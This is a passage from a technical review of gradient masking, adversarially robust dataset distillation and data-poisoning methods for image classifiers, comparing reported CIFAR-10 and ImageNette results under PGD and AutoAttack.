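Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tested a version of rescaling that doesn't require choosing a constant. At each step, it divides the logits by the gap between the top two, which makes that gap 1. With 100 steps of PGD, this cut the same network's accuracy from 79.12% to 40.15%, close to its AutoAttack score of 39.77%. For the 14 other CIFAR-10 networks they tested at 8/255, rescaling lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points. A large drop after rescaling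 is therefore a fairly specific sign of this kind of masking.

Tsilivis and colleagues did not run this test. Running it on the simple CNN trained on adv-KIP data would take little compute and would probably settle the question. If accuracy under PGD fell from 67% to nearly zero, the scale of the logits would be the reason gradient attacks fail. If accuracy stayed high, there would have to be another reason, perhaps the shape of the loss surface.

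Using 64-bit arithmetic would be a less complete test. The true-class weight would disappear at a gap of about 37 instead of 17, and the other weights would disappear at a gap between 708 and 745. PGD should then do much better on images whose gaps fall between the old and new thresholds. But if the gaps were even larger, the attack could fail in 64 bits for the same reason as in 32.

Attacks on cross-entropy also fail on other models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked a ResNet-20 with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other. Robust accuracy should then be zero, but the iterative attacks on cross-entropy never reduced it to zero, and one of them left it at 16% in one test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) suggests another numerical cause, an extra logarithm that may have made the gradients of one defence unstable.

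### Masking without rounding

Gradients can mislead an attacker even when they are calculated accurately. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a denoising network in front of a fixed classifier. They adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶. A 50-step PGD attack with five restarts then lowered accuracy by only a few percent, and the combined model also resisted APGD and FAB-T. Yet an attack that replaced the true gradient with an approximation succeeded nearly every time. Every part of the model was differentiable, and the researchers ran checks to rule out numerical anomalies.

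Gradient masking may not require overconfidence either. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes masking in a network trained on single-step FGSM attacks with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by setting the target probability of the true class slightly below 1.

Overconfidence seems to better explain why gradient attacks fail on the networks trained on adv-KIP data. FAB-T failed against the model with the denoiser but reduced the simple CNN's accuracy to zero. This suggests that the simple CNN's logits still provide good directions for an attack, and that most of the problem arises when cross-entropy combines the logits.

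### Why optimising against PGD can produce masking

Any method that trains against PGD minimises the loss on the perturbation PGD finds, δ_PGD, which may not be the worst one available. Let s ≥ 0 be the amount by which the attack falls short. Then

$$L(x+\delta_{\text{PGD}})=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;-\;s$$

An optimiser can reduce the measured loss either by reducing the true worst-case loss, which is robustness, or by increasing the shortfall between the worst-case loss and the loss that PGD finds, which is masking. Suppose the worst-case loss is 3 and PGD finds a perturbation with a loss of 2.8. If a change to the model raises the worst-case loss to 4 and the shortfall from 0.2 to 3.5, the measured loss falls to 0.5. The optimiser minimises only the measured loss, so this change counts as a large improvement even though the model is now more vulnerable.

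This could have happened in adv-KIP, which optimises the data against PGD on the kernel predictor. But it can't explain all the masking, because the robust-features dataset produces similar masking. Ilyas and colleagues made that dataset by matching the activations of an adversarially trained network, without attacking a classifier trained on the new images. At least one source of masking in the final networks must therefore be in the last stage, where a network trains on fixed images and researchers select settings by PGD accuracy.

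Adversarial training minimises the same kind of loss but usually produces real robustness. Tsilivis and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Part of the answer may be that training on attacks against the current network penalises overconfidence. When the network misclassifies an attacked training image, the loss is about the gap between the wrong class's logit and the correct one's, so scaling up the logits increases the loss. On a fixed dataset, the network can eventually fit every image, and larger logits then no longer raise the loss on any of them. This would explain why adversarially trained networks are less confident, but it only covers masking caused by the scale of the logits.

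### When adversarial training masks gradients too

Adversarial training sometimes fails in this way too. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied the loss that Tsilivis and colleagues had borrowed for adv-KIP, but in its usual role, training a network's weights. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255 and found that runs differing only in random seed could end very differently.

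| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD on DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

Anyone choosing between these two networks by PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust.

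Rounding probably doesn't cause this masking, because switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR barely lowers the unstable network's accuracy. The gradient-free Square attack lowers it a lot. Plots of the loss around an image were jagged for the unstable network, so the gradient at one point poorly predicted the loss a short distance away.

Li, Liang and colleagues counted a run as unstable when its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. With their default settings, including a weight of 3 on the TRADES stability term, seven of ten runs were unstable. All ten were unstable at a weight of 1, and none were at 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made instability more likely. Instability was rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at a weight of 1 and none at 3 or 6.

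They trace the problem to that stability term, which ignores the label. The network can reduce the term by becoming stable, or by reaching weights where the attack no longer finds large differences. In the epoch when one run became unstable, the gradient of the stability term spiked repeatedly while that of the ordinary cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. At times, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. These observations support their explanation, although the detailed evidence comes from a few individual runs.

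Some runs recovered on their own after a sudden large update. Li, Liang and colleagues tried to trigger such updates by adding random noise to the first ten training batches after any epoch that showed signs of masking. They also excluded those epochs when selecting a network. Across the seeds that had produced unstable runs, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, almost the same as in regular runs, and PGD accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50%.

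To detect masking, they used a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. If PGD starts at the image x and stops at x′, where the gradient of the loss is v, then

$$\text{FOSC}=\varepsilon\,\|v\|_1-\langle x'-x,\;v\rangle$$

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. It is zero when every pixel has moved as far as it can in the direction of its gradient, and large when the attack has stopped where following the gradient could still raise the loss substantially. In the unstable runs, FOSC jumped even though PGD accuracy hardly changed. But FOSC is also zero when the gradient v is zero, so it would not reveal a failed attack on a network whose gradients had all rounded to zero.

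## Do newer robust dataset distillation methods hold up?

The kernel in adv-KIP was slow to compute and only approximated the networks that people train. Other methods instead optimise the data through ordinary finite networks, usually by adapting a dataset distillation method. The resulting models keep some accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an improvement. But researchers have mostly tested them at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, not 8/255, and most of the datasets have at most 50 images per class, so the classifiers often misclassify half of the unaltered test images.

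### Ordinary distilled data

The baseline for judging these methods is how robust a network becomes after training on distilled data not designed for robustness. In *DD-RobustBench*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2024) measured this for nine distillation methods. They distilled each training set, trained a randomly initialised network on the result and attacked the original test images. They used FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and three other gradient attacks (CW, VMI-FGSM and Jitter). An earlier benchmark by Chen and colleagues (2023) had tested robustness only with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction.

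Wu, Du and colleagues conclude that models trained on distilled data are more robust than models trained on the original images, and that smaller distilled sets do better than larger ones. Their benchmark's main CIFAR-10 results use a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 at which KIP's distilled sets gave no robustness, so the two findings may not conflict.

The benchmark also uses a metric called the drop rate, the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses under attack:

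$$\text{drop rate}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}\times 100\%$$

Models with low clean accuracy can have a good drop rate because they have little accuracy to lose. On CIFAR-10, for example, a classifier that always gives the same answer keeps its 10% accuracy under attack, so its drop rate is a perfect 0%. The table below shows this effect for three of the methods, with scores on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 2/255. MTT makes images that take a network through the same weights during training as the real data would, SRe2L reconstructs images from a trained network, and D4M generates them with a diffusion model.

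| Method | Images per class | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRe2L | 1 | 13.49% | 7.17% | 47% |
| SRe2L | 50 | 63.28% | 16.12% | 75% |
| D4M | 1 | 23.39% | 8.86% | 62% |
| D4M | 50 | 69.81% | 23.08% | 67% |
| MTT | 1 | 45.74% | 19.79% | 57% |
| MTT | 50 | 70.45% | 19.19% | 73% |

The claim that smaller sets are more robust depends heavily on the metric. The smaller set has the lower drop rate in every comparison, but the larger set gives more than twice the robust accuracy with SRe2L and D4M, and about the same with MTT. The one-image SRe2L set has the lowest drop rate in the table, yet a classifier that always gave the same answer would be more accurate under attack.

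The claim that distilled images give more robustness than the original images is better supported, at least at 2/255. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that an ordinary ResNet-18 keeps 6.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 18.51% for a network trained on ten D4M images per class. Part of the difference may come from the architecture, since the network trained on D4M images was much simpler, with three convolutional blocks.

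The advantage at 2/255 doesn't extend to the standard budget of 8/255. The same D4M model has 48.16% clean accuracy, which AutoAttack lowers to 32.19% at 1/255, 10.23% at 3/255 and 5.07% at 4/255. Most of the images it classifies correctly have an adversarial example within 2/255. At 8/255, PGD alone lowers accuracy to 0.33%.

We don't know why distilled data helps at small budgets. A few synthetic images may convey mostly coarse patterns, which take larger perturbations to disturb, but the benchmark's experiments on the parts of the distillation process don't settle this. Wu, Du and colleagues found that clustering the real images made little difference, while crop and cutout augmentation and too high a downsampling factor lowered robustness. (Cutout blanks out a patch of the image.)

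### Learning a full-size robust dataset

Wu, Li and colleagues did not try to compress the data. They started from the original training images xᵢ and looked for altered versions, X^rob, that would make standard training produce a robust network. Their objective contains three nested optimisations:

$$\min_{X^{\text{rob}}}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta(X^{\text{rob}})}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \theta(X^{\text{rob}})=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i^{\text{rob}}),\,y_i\big)$$

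The expression on the right trains a network on the altered images. The maximisation attacks that network on the original images, and the outer minimisation changes the altered images to reduce the damage. Adv-KIP has the same structure but replaces the training with a kernel formula.

To save memory, Wu, Li and colleagues differentiate through only one step of training. For each batch, the algorithm does the following.

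1. Update the network's weights with one gradient step on the altered images.
2. Attack the matching original images with PGD, using the updated network.
3. Move every pixel of the altered images by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the loss on the attacked images.

This captures a pixel's effect on the next set of weights but not on the rest of training, so the images are tuned to the weights that one network happened to pass through.

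Wu, Li and colleagues also prove that their objective works for a linear classifier on data like the toy case with 101 numbers, where one number is reliable and the others are weak. One optimal dataset keeps the reliable number and sets all the weak ones to a constant. This is neater than replacing them with noise because, if both labels are equally common in the training set, the average of the label times a constant is exactly zero. The toy classifier then puts no weight on the weak numbers even with 100 training examples, and it scores 90% with or without an attack. In photographs, nobody knows which patterns to hold constant, so the algorithm has to find them by gradient descent.

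To test the data, they took a ResNet-18 trained on the original images and fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the altered ones. They used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a separate dataset for each budget. They also fine-tuned networks on PGD examples that they had made once and saved with the correct labels.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Clean, 2/255 version | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Clean, 4/255 version | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
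|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 93.23% | 6.28% | 93.23% | 0.02% |
| Saved attacks on an ordinary network | 84.66% | 48.21% | 80.48% | 17.86% |
| Saved attacks on a robust network | 86.06% | 10.51% | 85.83% | 0.21% |
| Public robust-features dataset | 77.53% | 36.36% | 78.61% | 14.56% |
| Learned robust dataset | 87.19% | 54.74% | 85.55% | 26.79% |

These are the best AutoAttack results of any method here that doesn't use attacks in the final training. At 4/255, no network trained on adv-KIP data scored above 6.20%. The robust-features dataset's score at 4/255 is close to the 12.76% from the earlier AutoAttack test with data augmentation, which makes the evaluation more believable.

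The effect of data alone is less clear from these results, because the networks did not start from random weights. A dataset made by simply saving attacks on an ordinary network achieved 48.21% at 2/255, most of the optimised dataset's 54.74%. Those saved images target the weaknesses of a network similar to the one that then trains on them, or possibly the same one. Fine-tuning on them therefore resembles a single round of adversarial training, and it might help a network trained from scratch much less. However, Wu, Li and colleagues report that the dataset they made with ResNet-18 also transfers reasonably well to ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

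A smaller version of the dataset, with a tenth as many images as the original training set, still helped. Robust accuracy at 2/255 was 37.69% and clean accuracy was 83.26%. However, this version still had 500 images per class, far more than the distilled sets below, and the starting network had already been trained on the full training set.

The paper's introduction compares 59.52% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 with an earlier best of 48.20% "in the same setting", but the settings differ. Ilyas and colleagues measured the earlier figure with PGD on a ResNet-50, while the new one comes from AutoAttack on a fine-tuned ResNet-18. AutoAttack is the stronger attack, which should favour the older result, but the fine-tuning and the change of architecture could favour the newer one.

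Making the CIFAR-10 dataset took about two hours on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning on it took at most ten minutes. Wu, Li and colleagues say that adversarial training takes more than a day on the same processor. However, their algorithm also runs a ten-step attack on every batch. A useful comparison would be to fine-tune the same starting network adversarially for two hours, but they left out adversarial training because, they say, it produces a classifier and not a dataset.

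### GUARD and curvature

GUARD adds a robustness term to distillation methods that rely on a network trained on real images. Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) built it mainly on SRe2L in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*. SRe2L trains a network on the original dataset, reconstructs synthetic images from that network, and labels them with class probabilities from a trained network.

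The obvious way to make SRe2L robust is to train the original network adversarially. Xue, Li and colleagues tried this on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, with a perturbation budget of 1/255. With ten images per class, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.99% to 9.96%, but clean accuracy fell from 42.42% to 12.81%. Always guessing the same class would also get about 10% under attack, so the gain isn't evidence of robustness.

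GUARD instead changes the shape of the loss around each real image. For a small perturbation v, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+v)\approx \ell(x)+\nabla\ell(x)^{\top}v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. If v has length at most ρ and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures the strongest upward curvature, the loss after the worst perturbation is at most

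$$\ell(x)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|+\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_1$$

Both a steep slope and high curvature in the loss help the attacker. Xue, Li and colleagues drop the slope term, arguing that it is small if the loss is convex and the data is well distilled. That is hard to justify because a deep network's loss is generally not convex in the image. The slope term also shrinks more slowly than the curvature term as the attack budget ρ shrinks. With a slope of 2, a curvature of 10 and a ρ of 0.1, the slope adds 0.2 to the bound and the curvature adds 0.05.

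To avoid computing H, they measure how much the gradient changes over a short step in its own direction. With z as the gradient scaled to length 1, the network's training loss becomes

$$\ell_R(x)=\ell(x)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

GUARD used h = 3 and λ = 100. Each iteration took 0.007 seconds, compared with 2.198 seconds for adversarial training inside distillation. With 50 ImageNette images per class, GUARD reached 42.47% accuracy under AutoAttack, while penalising the slope instead of the curvature gave at most 35.59%. So penalising curvature worked better in practice, even though the argument for ignoring the slope is weak.

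The table below compares GUARD with SRe2L and MTT on ImageNette, with AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Images per class | SRe2L: clean | SRe2L: AutoAttack | GUARD: clean | GUARD: AutoAttack | MTT: clean | MTT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.42% | 4.99% | 57.93% | 19.69% | 58.43% | 33.72% |
| 50 | 80.15% | 12.91% | 80.86% | 42.47% | 59.69% | 35.46% |
| 100 | 85.83% | 17.93% | 83.39% | 64.84% | 64.33% | 39.46% |

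GUARD is a large improvement on SRe2L in every row, and with 50 or 100 images per class the gain can't be due to a change in clean accuracy. With ten images per class, MTT is 14 points ahead of GUARD under AutoAttack at nearly the same clean accuracy, although the paper states that GUARD consistently beats MTT. TESLA, another method not designed for robustness, beats GUARD in the same test, with 24.48%. However, Xue, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the GUARD images and a simpler convolutional network on the MTT and TESLA images, because those two methods did poorly with a ResNet.

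On CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, adding GUARD to SRe2L raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.45% to 32.24% and left clean accuracy at 44%. This is good evidence of some added robustness, but the attack's perturbations were limited to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit.

Some of the other scores cannot be right. Adding GUARD to DC, an early distillation method, reportedly gave 30.95% clean accuracy and 46.88% accuracy under PGD with one CIFAR-10 image per class. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The ImageNette results with 100 images per class are also odd, though less so. GUARD's model scored 57.50% under 100-step PGD and 64.84% under AutoAttack. If both attacks used the same model and perturbation budget, its robust accuracy is at most 57.50%.

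### Matching adversarial trajectories

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, adapted MTT's approach. In trajectory matching, researchers train a network on the full dataset and save its weights after every epoch. They then start another network from the weights saved at some point t, train it on the synthetic images for N steps, and compare the result with the weights that the original network had M epochs after t. The loss is

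$$L_{\text{match}}=\frac{\|\theta^{S}_{t+N}-\theta^{D}_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^{D}_{t+M}-\theta^{D}_{t}\|^2}$$

where S marks the weights after training on synthetic images and D marks the saved ones. Dividing by how far the saved weights moved gives the distance a common scale. The method changes the synthetic images by gradient descent until a few steps of training on them reproduce several epochs of training on the real data.

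Replacing the saved weights with those of an adversarially trained network might be expected to produce a robust dataset. When Lai, Ding and colleagues tried it, both clean and robust accuracy fell. They found that the weights change more abruptly during adversarial training than during standard training, and concluded that a small synthetic set cannot reproduce such jumps. Their method, MAT, therefore follows a running average of the weights:

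$$\theta^{\text{EMA}}_t=\alpha\,\theta^{\text{EMA}}_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

When α is 0.999, each update moves the average a thousandth of the way towards the current weights. The experiment below separates the effects of adversarial training and averaging. It uses ten CIFAR-10 images per class and a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255.

| How the saved weights were made | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
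|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.28% | 5.55% |
| Adversarial training | 50.62% | 4.80% |
| Standard training with averaging | 51.65% | 7.03% |
| Adversarial training with averaging | 53.03% | 11.85% |

The combination clearly beats either change alone, so the data passes some property of the adversarially trained network to the new one. But the effect is small, since 11.85% is barely above the 10% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. With 50 images per class the score falls to 10.72%, although the ordinary distillation methods in the same test reached at most 4.27%. On CIFAR-100, where always giving the same answer scores 1%, MAT reaches 4.53% with ten images per class, and the best of the other methods reaches 4.04%.

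Lai, Ding and colleagues ran AutoAttack in one experiment, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. MAT's accuracy was 12.21%, compared with 14.33% under PGD. The set size is ten images per class in the caption but one in the text, and the clean and PGD scores match the paper's one-image results elsewhere. The small gap between the two attacks suggests that gradient masking is not a major problem for MAT at that set size. Oddly, the baseline's accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (8.21%) than under PGD (6.48%). AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as ten ordinary PGD steps.

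The one-image set also helped networks of other designs slightly. Under PGD at 4/255, a ResNet-18 had 2.07% accuracy when trained on MTT images and 7.06% when trained on the one-image set. The same change raised VGG11's accuracy from 2.28% to 5.16% and AlexNet's from 7.54% to 11.75%.

Using stronger attacks during the original training also failed to make the method suitable for larger budgets. When Lai, Ding and colleagues raised the training budget from 4/255 to 6/255 or 8/255, both clean and robust accuracy fell, even though the test budget stayed at 4/255. They suspect that the stronger attacks damage the weights the synthetic data has to follow.

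### Aligning representations: ROME and C2R

ROME, which Zhou and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2025, works on a network's internal representation of each image instead of its weights. Li, Ma and colleagues describe its objective as a weighted sum of a classification loss on the synthetic images and a robustness term:

$$L_{\text{rob}}=\sum_{c}\big\|\mu_c-\tilde\mu_c\big\|^2$$

Here μ_c is the average representation of the synthetic images of class c, and μ̃_c is the average for their attacked versions. The term is small when attacks barely change each class's average representation, but this can happen even when the representations of individual images change a lot. If an attack shifts one cat image from 0 to 2 on some feature and another from 2 to 0, the class average doesn't change and the loss is zero. The term also doesn't encourage separation between the representations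 of different classes, such as cats and dogs.

C2R, the method that Li, Ma and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, tries to fix both problems. It measures how close each image is to being misclassified with the robust margin, the smallest lead that the true class's logit has over the best wrong one anywhere within the budget:

$$m(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big[f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

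The classifier is robust on x exactly when m(x) is positive. C2R estimates the margin m with a fast version of PGD and gives the image a score of 1 − m, or zero if that is negative. An image with a margin of 0.4 after the attack scores 0.6, and one with a margin of −0.5 scores 1.5. In each round, the algorithm works through the images from highest score to lowest, on the theory that the smallest margins determine robust accuracy.

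In the published pseudocode, these scores affect the synthetic data less directly than this suggests. The algorithm scores the original training images, sorts them and splits them into batches, then updates synthetic images that have the same labels as those in each batch. The score of a cat photograph therefore affects when the algorithm updates synthetic cats, but not which ones. The estimated margin also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes a margin of 0.4 to 4 and its score to zero, without making the image any harder to attack.

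The robustness term is a contrastive loss, which compares images in pairs. For an image i in a batch of M, let P(i) contain its attacked copy and the other images of its class, along with their attacked copies. Let A(i) contain all of those plus the images of other classes and their attacked copies. If s_ia is the similarity between the representations of i and a, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CRL}}=-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{a\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ia}/\tau)}{\sum_{b\in A(i)}\exp(s_{ib}/\tau)}$$

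The constant τ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.9 to its attacked copy and 0.8 to a picture of a dog. With no other images, the loss for the cat is 0.31. If its similarity to the dog falls to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.02. ROME's term would be the same in both cases.

Each part of C2R raised robust accuracy in the paper's own tests. With ten CIFAR-10 images per class, average robust accuracy at 2/255 was 24.81% with neither part, 26.73% with only the ordering by margin, 26.04% with only the contrastive loss, and 28.41% with both.

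### C2R under AutoAttack

Li, Ma and colleagues report that C2R beats earlier methods by 2.8% on average in experiments with FGSM, PGD, CW, VMI-FGSM and Jitter. The AutoAttack results, which are in an appendix, are less favourable. The table below compares C2R with ROME and D4M, which was not designed for robustness, on ten CIFAR-10 images per class.

| Attack | Budget | D4M | ROME | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
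| None | – | 48.16% | 47.94% | 48.31% |
| FGSM | 2/255 | 22.07% | 25.72% | 28.24% |
| PGD | 2/255 | 20.14% | 24.01% | 29.12% |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 32.19% | 28.89% | 30.56% |
| AutoAttack | 2/255 | 18.51% | 16.10% | 18.95% |
| AutoAttack | 3/255 | 10.23% | 5.84% | 6.38% |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 5.07% | 2.03% | 2.31% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.33% | 0.82% | 0.88% |

C2R, ROME and D4M have almost the same clean accuracy, so it can't explain their differences in robustness. At a budget of 2/255, C2R leads D4M by nine points under PGD but by only 0.44 points under AutoAttack. The scores are averages of five runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied, so the 0.44-point lead may be chance. Under AutoAttack, D4M is more robust than C2R at the other three budgets and more robust than ROME at all four, although ROME is ahead of D4M under PGD at 2/255.

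At 2/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by under two points for D4M, about eight for ROME and about ten for C2R. This suggests partial gradient masking in ROME and C2R, the two methods designed for robustness. Another sign is that single-step FGSM lowers C2R's accuracy slightly more than PGD does, whereas PGD is the stronger attack on D4M, as is usual. Both ROME and C2R generate gradient attacks while making the data, so the optimisation may have favoured images that make those attacks fail. The masking is much milder than with adv-KIP, where the simple CNN's accuracy fell from 67% to zero.

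This comparison may be unreliable for two reasons. D4M's scores under PGD at 2/255 match those in DD-RobustBench to two decimal places, so Li, Ma and colleagues probably copied them, and the two groups may have run their attacks with different settings. Li, Ma and colleagues' citation for AutoAttack is also wrong or misleading, because it refers to a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues on a different method, Adaptive Auto Attack. Their appendix describes a fixed, parameter-free combination of several attacks, which fits the standard AutoAttack of Croce and Hein. If C2R faced one attack and D4M the other, small differences between their scores would mean little.

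Ten images per class is C2R's worst size on CIFAR-10. Across five set sizes and four perturbation budgets, it beats D4M under AutoAttack in 15 of 20 cases. On CIFAR-100 it beats D4M in all 20. For example, with ten images per class and a budget of 2/255, C2R's accuracy under attack is 7.03% and D4M's is 3.70%, although D4M has higher clean accuracy.

C2R's lead is clearest with one CIFAR-10 image per class. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, it has 21.20% accuracy, compared with 7.88% for D4M. C2R also has higher clean accuracy (35.04% compared with 23.39%), but that explains only part of the gap, because C2R keeps 60% of its clean accuracy under this attack, compared with 34% for D4M. At 4/255, C2R has 13.36% accuracy, which is more than a classifier would get by always predicting the same class.

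But D4M is a weak baseline at that size. In DD-RobustBench, the MTT set with one image per class gave 45.74% clean accuracy and 19.79% under PGD at 2/255. C2R gets 23.84% under the same type of attack, about four points more than MTT, but its clean accuracy is more than ten points lower. ROME is close behind C2R, with 19.37% under AutoAttack. The C2R paper doesn't include MAT. With ten images per class, MAT reported 11.85% under PGD at 4/255 and 53.04% clean accuracy, compared with 6.84% and 48.31% for C2R. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have used different PGD settings.

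### What happens at the usual budget

At 8/255, C2R's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD is between 0.88% and 4.17% for every set size. This is below the 10% expected from random guessing, so we can tell without AutoAttack that C2R provides no useful robustness at this budget. For the other methods, we have AutoAttack results only at budgets of 4/255 or smaller. Their robustness generally falls quickly as the budget grows. Even for the best of them, the full-size dataset from Wu, Li and colleagues, robust accuracy halves between 2/255 and 4/255.

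The robustness to small perturbations is probably real in several cases. In the full-size test at 2/255, well over half of the images are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, and GUARD improves on SRe2L at 1/255 with no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. But some of the gains from small distilled sets also appear with ordinary distillation, and none of these methods produces networks nearly as robust as adversarial training does. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy at 8/255, and their accuracy would be at least as high for the smaller perturbations used here, since every perturbation within 2/255 is also within 8/255.

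## What do data-poisoning methods show about controlling robustness through data?

Data poisoning means altering training data to control how a model trained on it behaves. Most poisoning research aims to make models perform badly by changing their training images slightly, as an attacker might, or a photographer who doesn't want strangers training on their pictures. Making a robust dataset is almost the same optimisation problem with the opposite goal, but poisoning has been far more successful at the usual budget of 8/255.

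### The same problem with opposite goals

Let pᵢ be the change to training image i, and let f( · ; D + p) be the classifier that training on the altered images produces. A poisoner who wants to lower accuracy on ordinary test images solves

$$\max_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x;\,D+p),\,y\big)\Big]$$

A poisoner who wants to lower robustness solves

$$\max_{\|p_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta;\,D+p),\,y\big)\Big]$$

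The maker of a robust dataset minimises that same worst-case loss instead of maximising it.

The poisons described here keep the original labels and change the images so little that people can still use them normally, whereas adv-KIP may change images by any amount and adjust their labels. Poisoners also face the usual difficulty that a changed pixel affects the classifier through a whole training run, and their methods differ mainly in how they get around this.

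### Neural tangent generalization attacks

*Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) replaced the training run with the NTK formula a year before adv-KIP did. Its attack, NTGA, uses the formula to predict what an infinitely wide network would output after training on the altered images for a time t. NTGA holds back 15% of the training images and computes the loss of these predictions on them. It then moves every pixel of the other images by a small step in the direction that raises this loss, resets any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats this ten times.

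The full kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 would be too large, so Yuan and Wu split the images into blocks of 4,000 and solved each block separately, which took about five hours. Larger blocks did more damage. With a fully connected kernel, a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images had 89.78% test accuracy with single-image blocks, 80.34% with blocks of 100, and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. Most of the damage therefore comes from small changes that work together across many images.

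With a convolutional kernel and a budget of 8/255, NTGA cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 91.92% to 33.29% and that of a DenseNet-121 from 92.71% to 37.79%. These networks differ from the kernel in architecture and loss function, and were trained with data augmentation. A kernel can evidently predict real networks well enough for an attack to damage them, so adv-KIP's failure does not simply show that kernels are useless for predicting deep networks.

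The attack's strength also depends on the training time t used in the formula. By time t, the network has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ηλt) of each pattern, where η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. A small t therefore directs the attack at patterns that networks learn early. The ResNet-18's accuracy was 33.29% with t = 8, 52.51% with t = 4,096 and 81.45% with infinite t. Yuan and Wu explain that people usually stop training before a perturbation designed for infinite t takes effect. Adv-KIP also uses the formula for infinite t, but its networks trained for up to 2,000 epochs, so the difference between assumed and actual training time may matter less there.

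### Unlearnable examples

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, used noise that makes the training images easier to classify:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The algorithm trains a network for a few steps, then uses PGD in reverse to find the noise that most *reduces* the loss on each image. It alternates between the two until the network makes almost no errors on the training set. A network later trained on these images quickly reaches a low loss by using the noise, which leaves little training signal for learning what the pictures show.

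Adding separate noise to each training image, with a budget of 8/255, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93%. Adding the same noise to every image in a class, so that the noise alone identifies the label, lowered it to 16.42%. The noise was generated with a ResNet-18, but it also lowered the accuracy of VGG-11, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the noise acts as a very useful feature that exists only in the training set. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) fitted a simple linear classifier to the training images to test how easy such features are to learn. The classifier reached 48.04% training accuracy on the original CIFAR-10, 99.79% on the NTGA version and 99.98% on the unlearnable examples. However, a poison can work without such an easy shortcut.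 Autoregressive noise, another poison, gave only 48.75% in the same test, yet it lowered a ResNet-50's test accuracy to 57.95%.

### Adversarial examples as poisons

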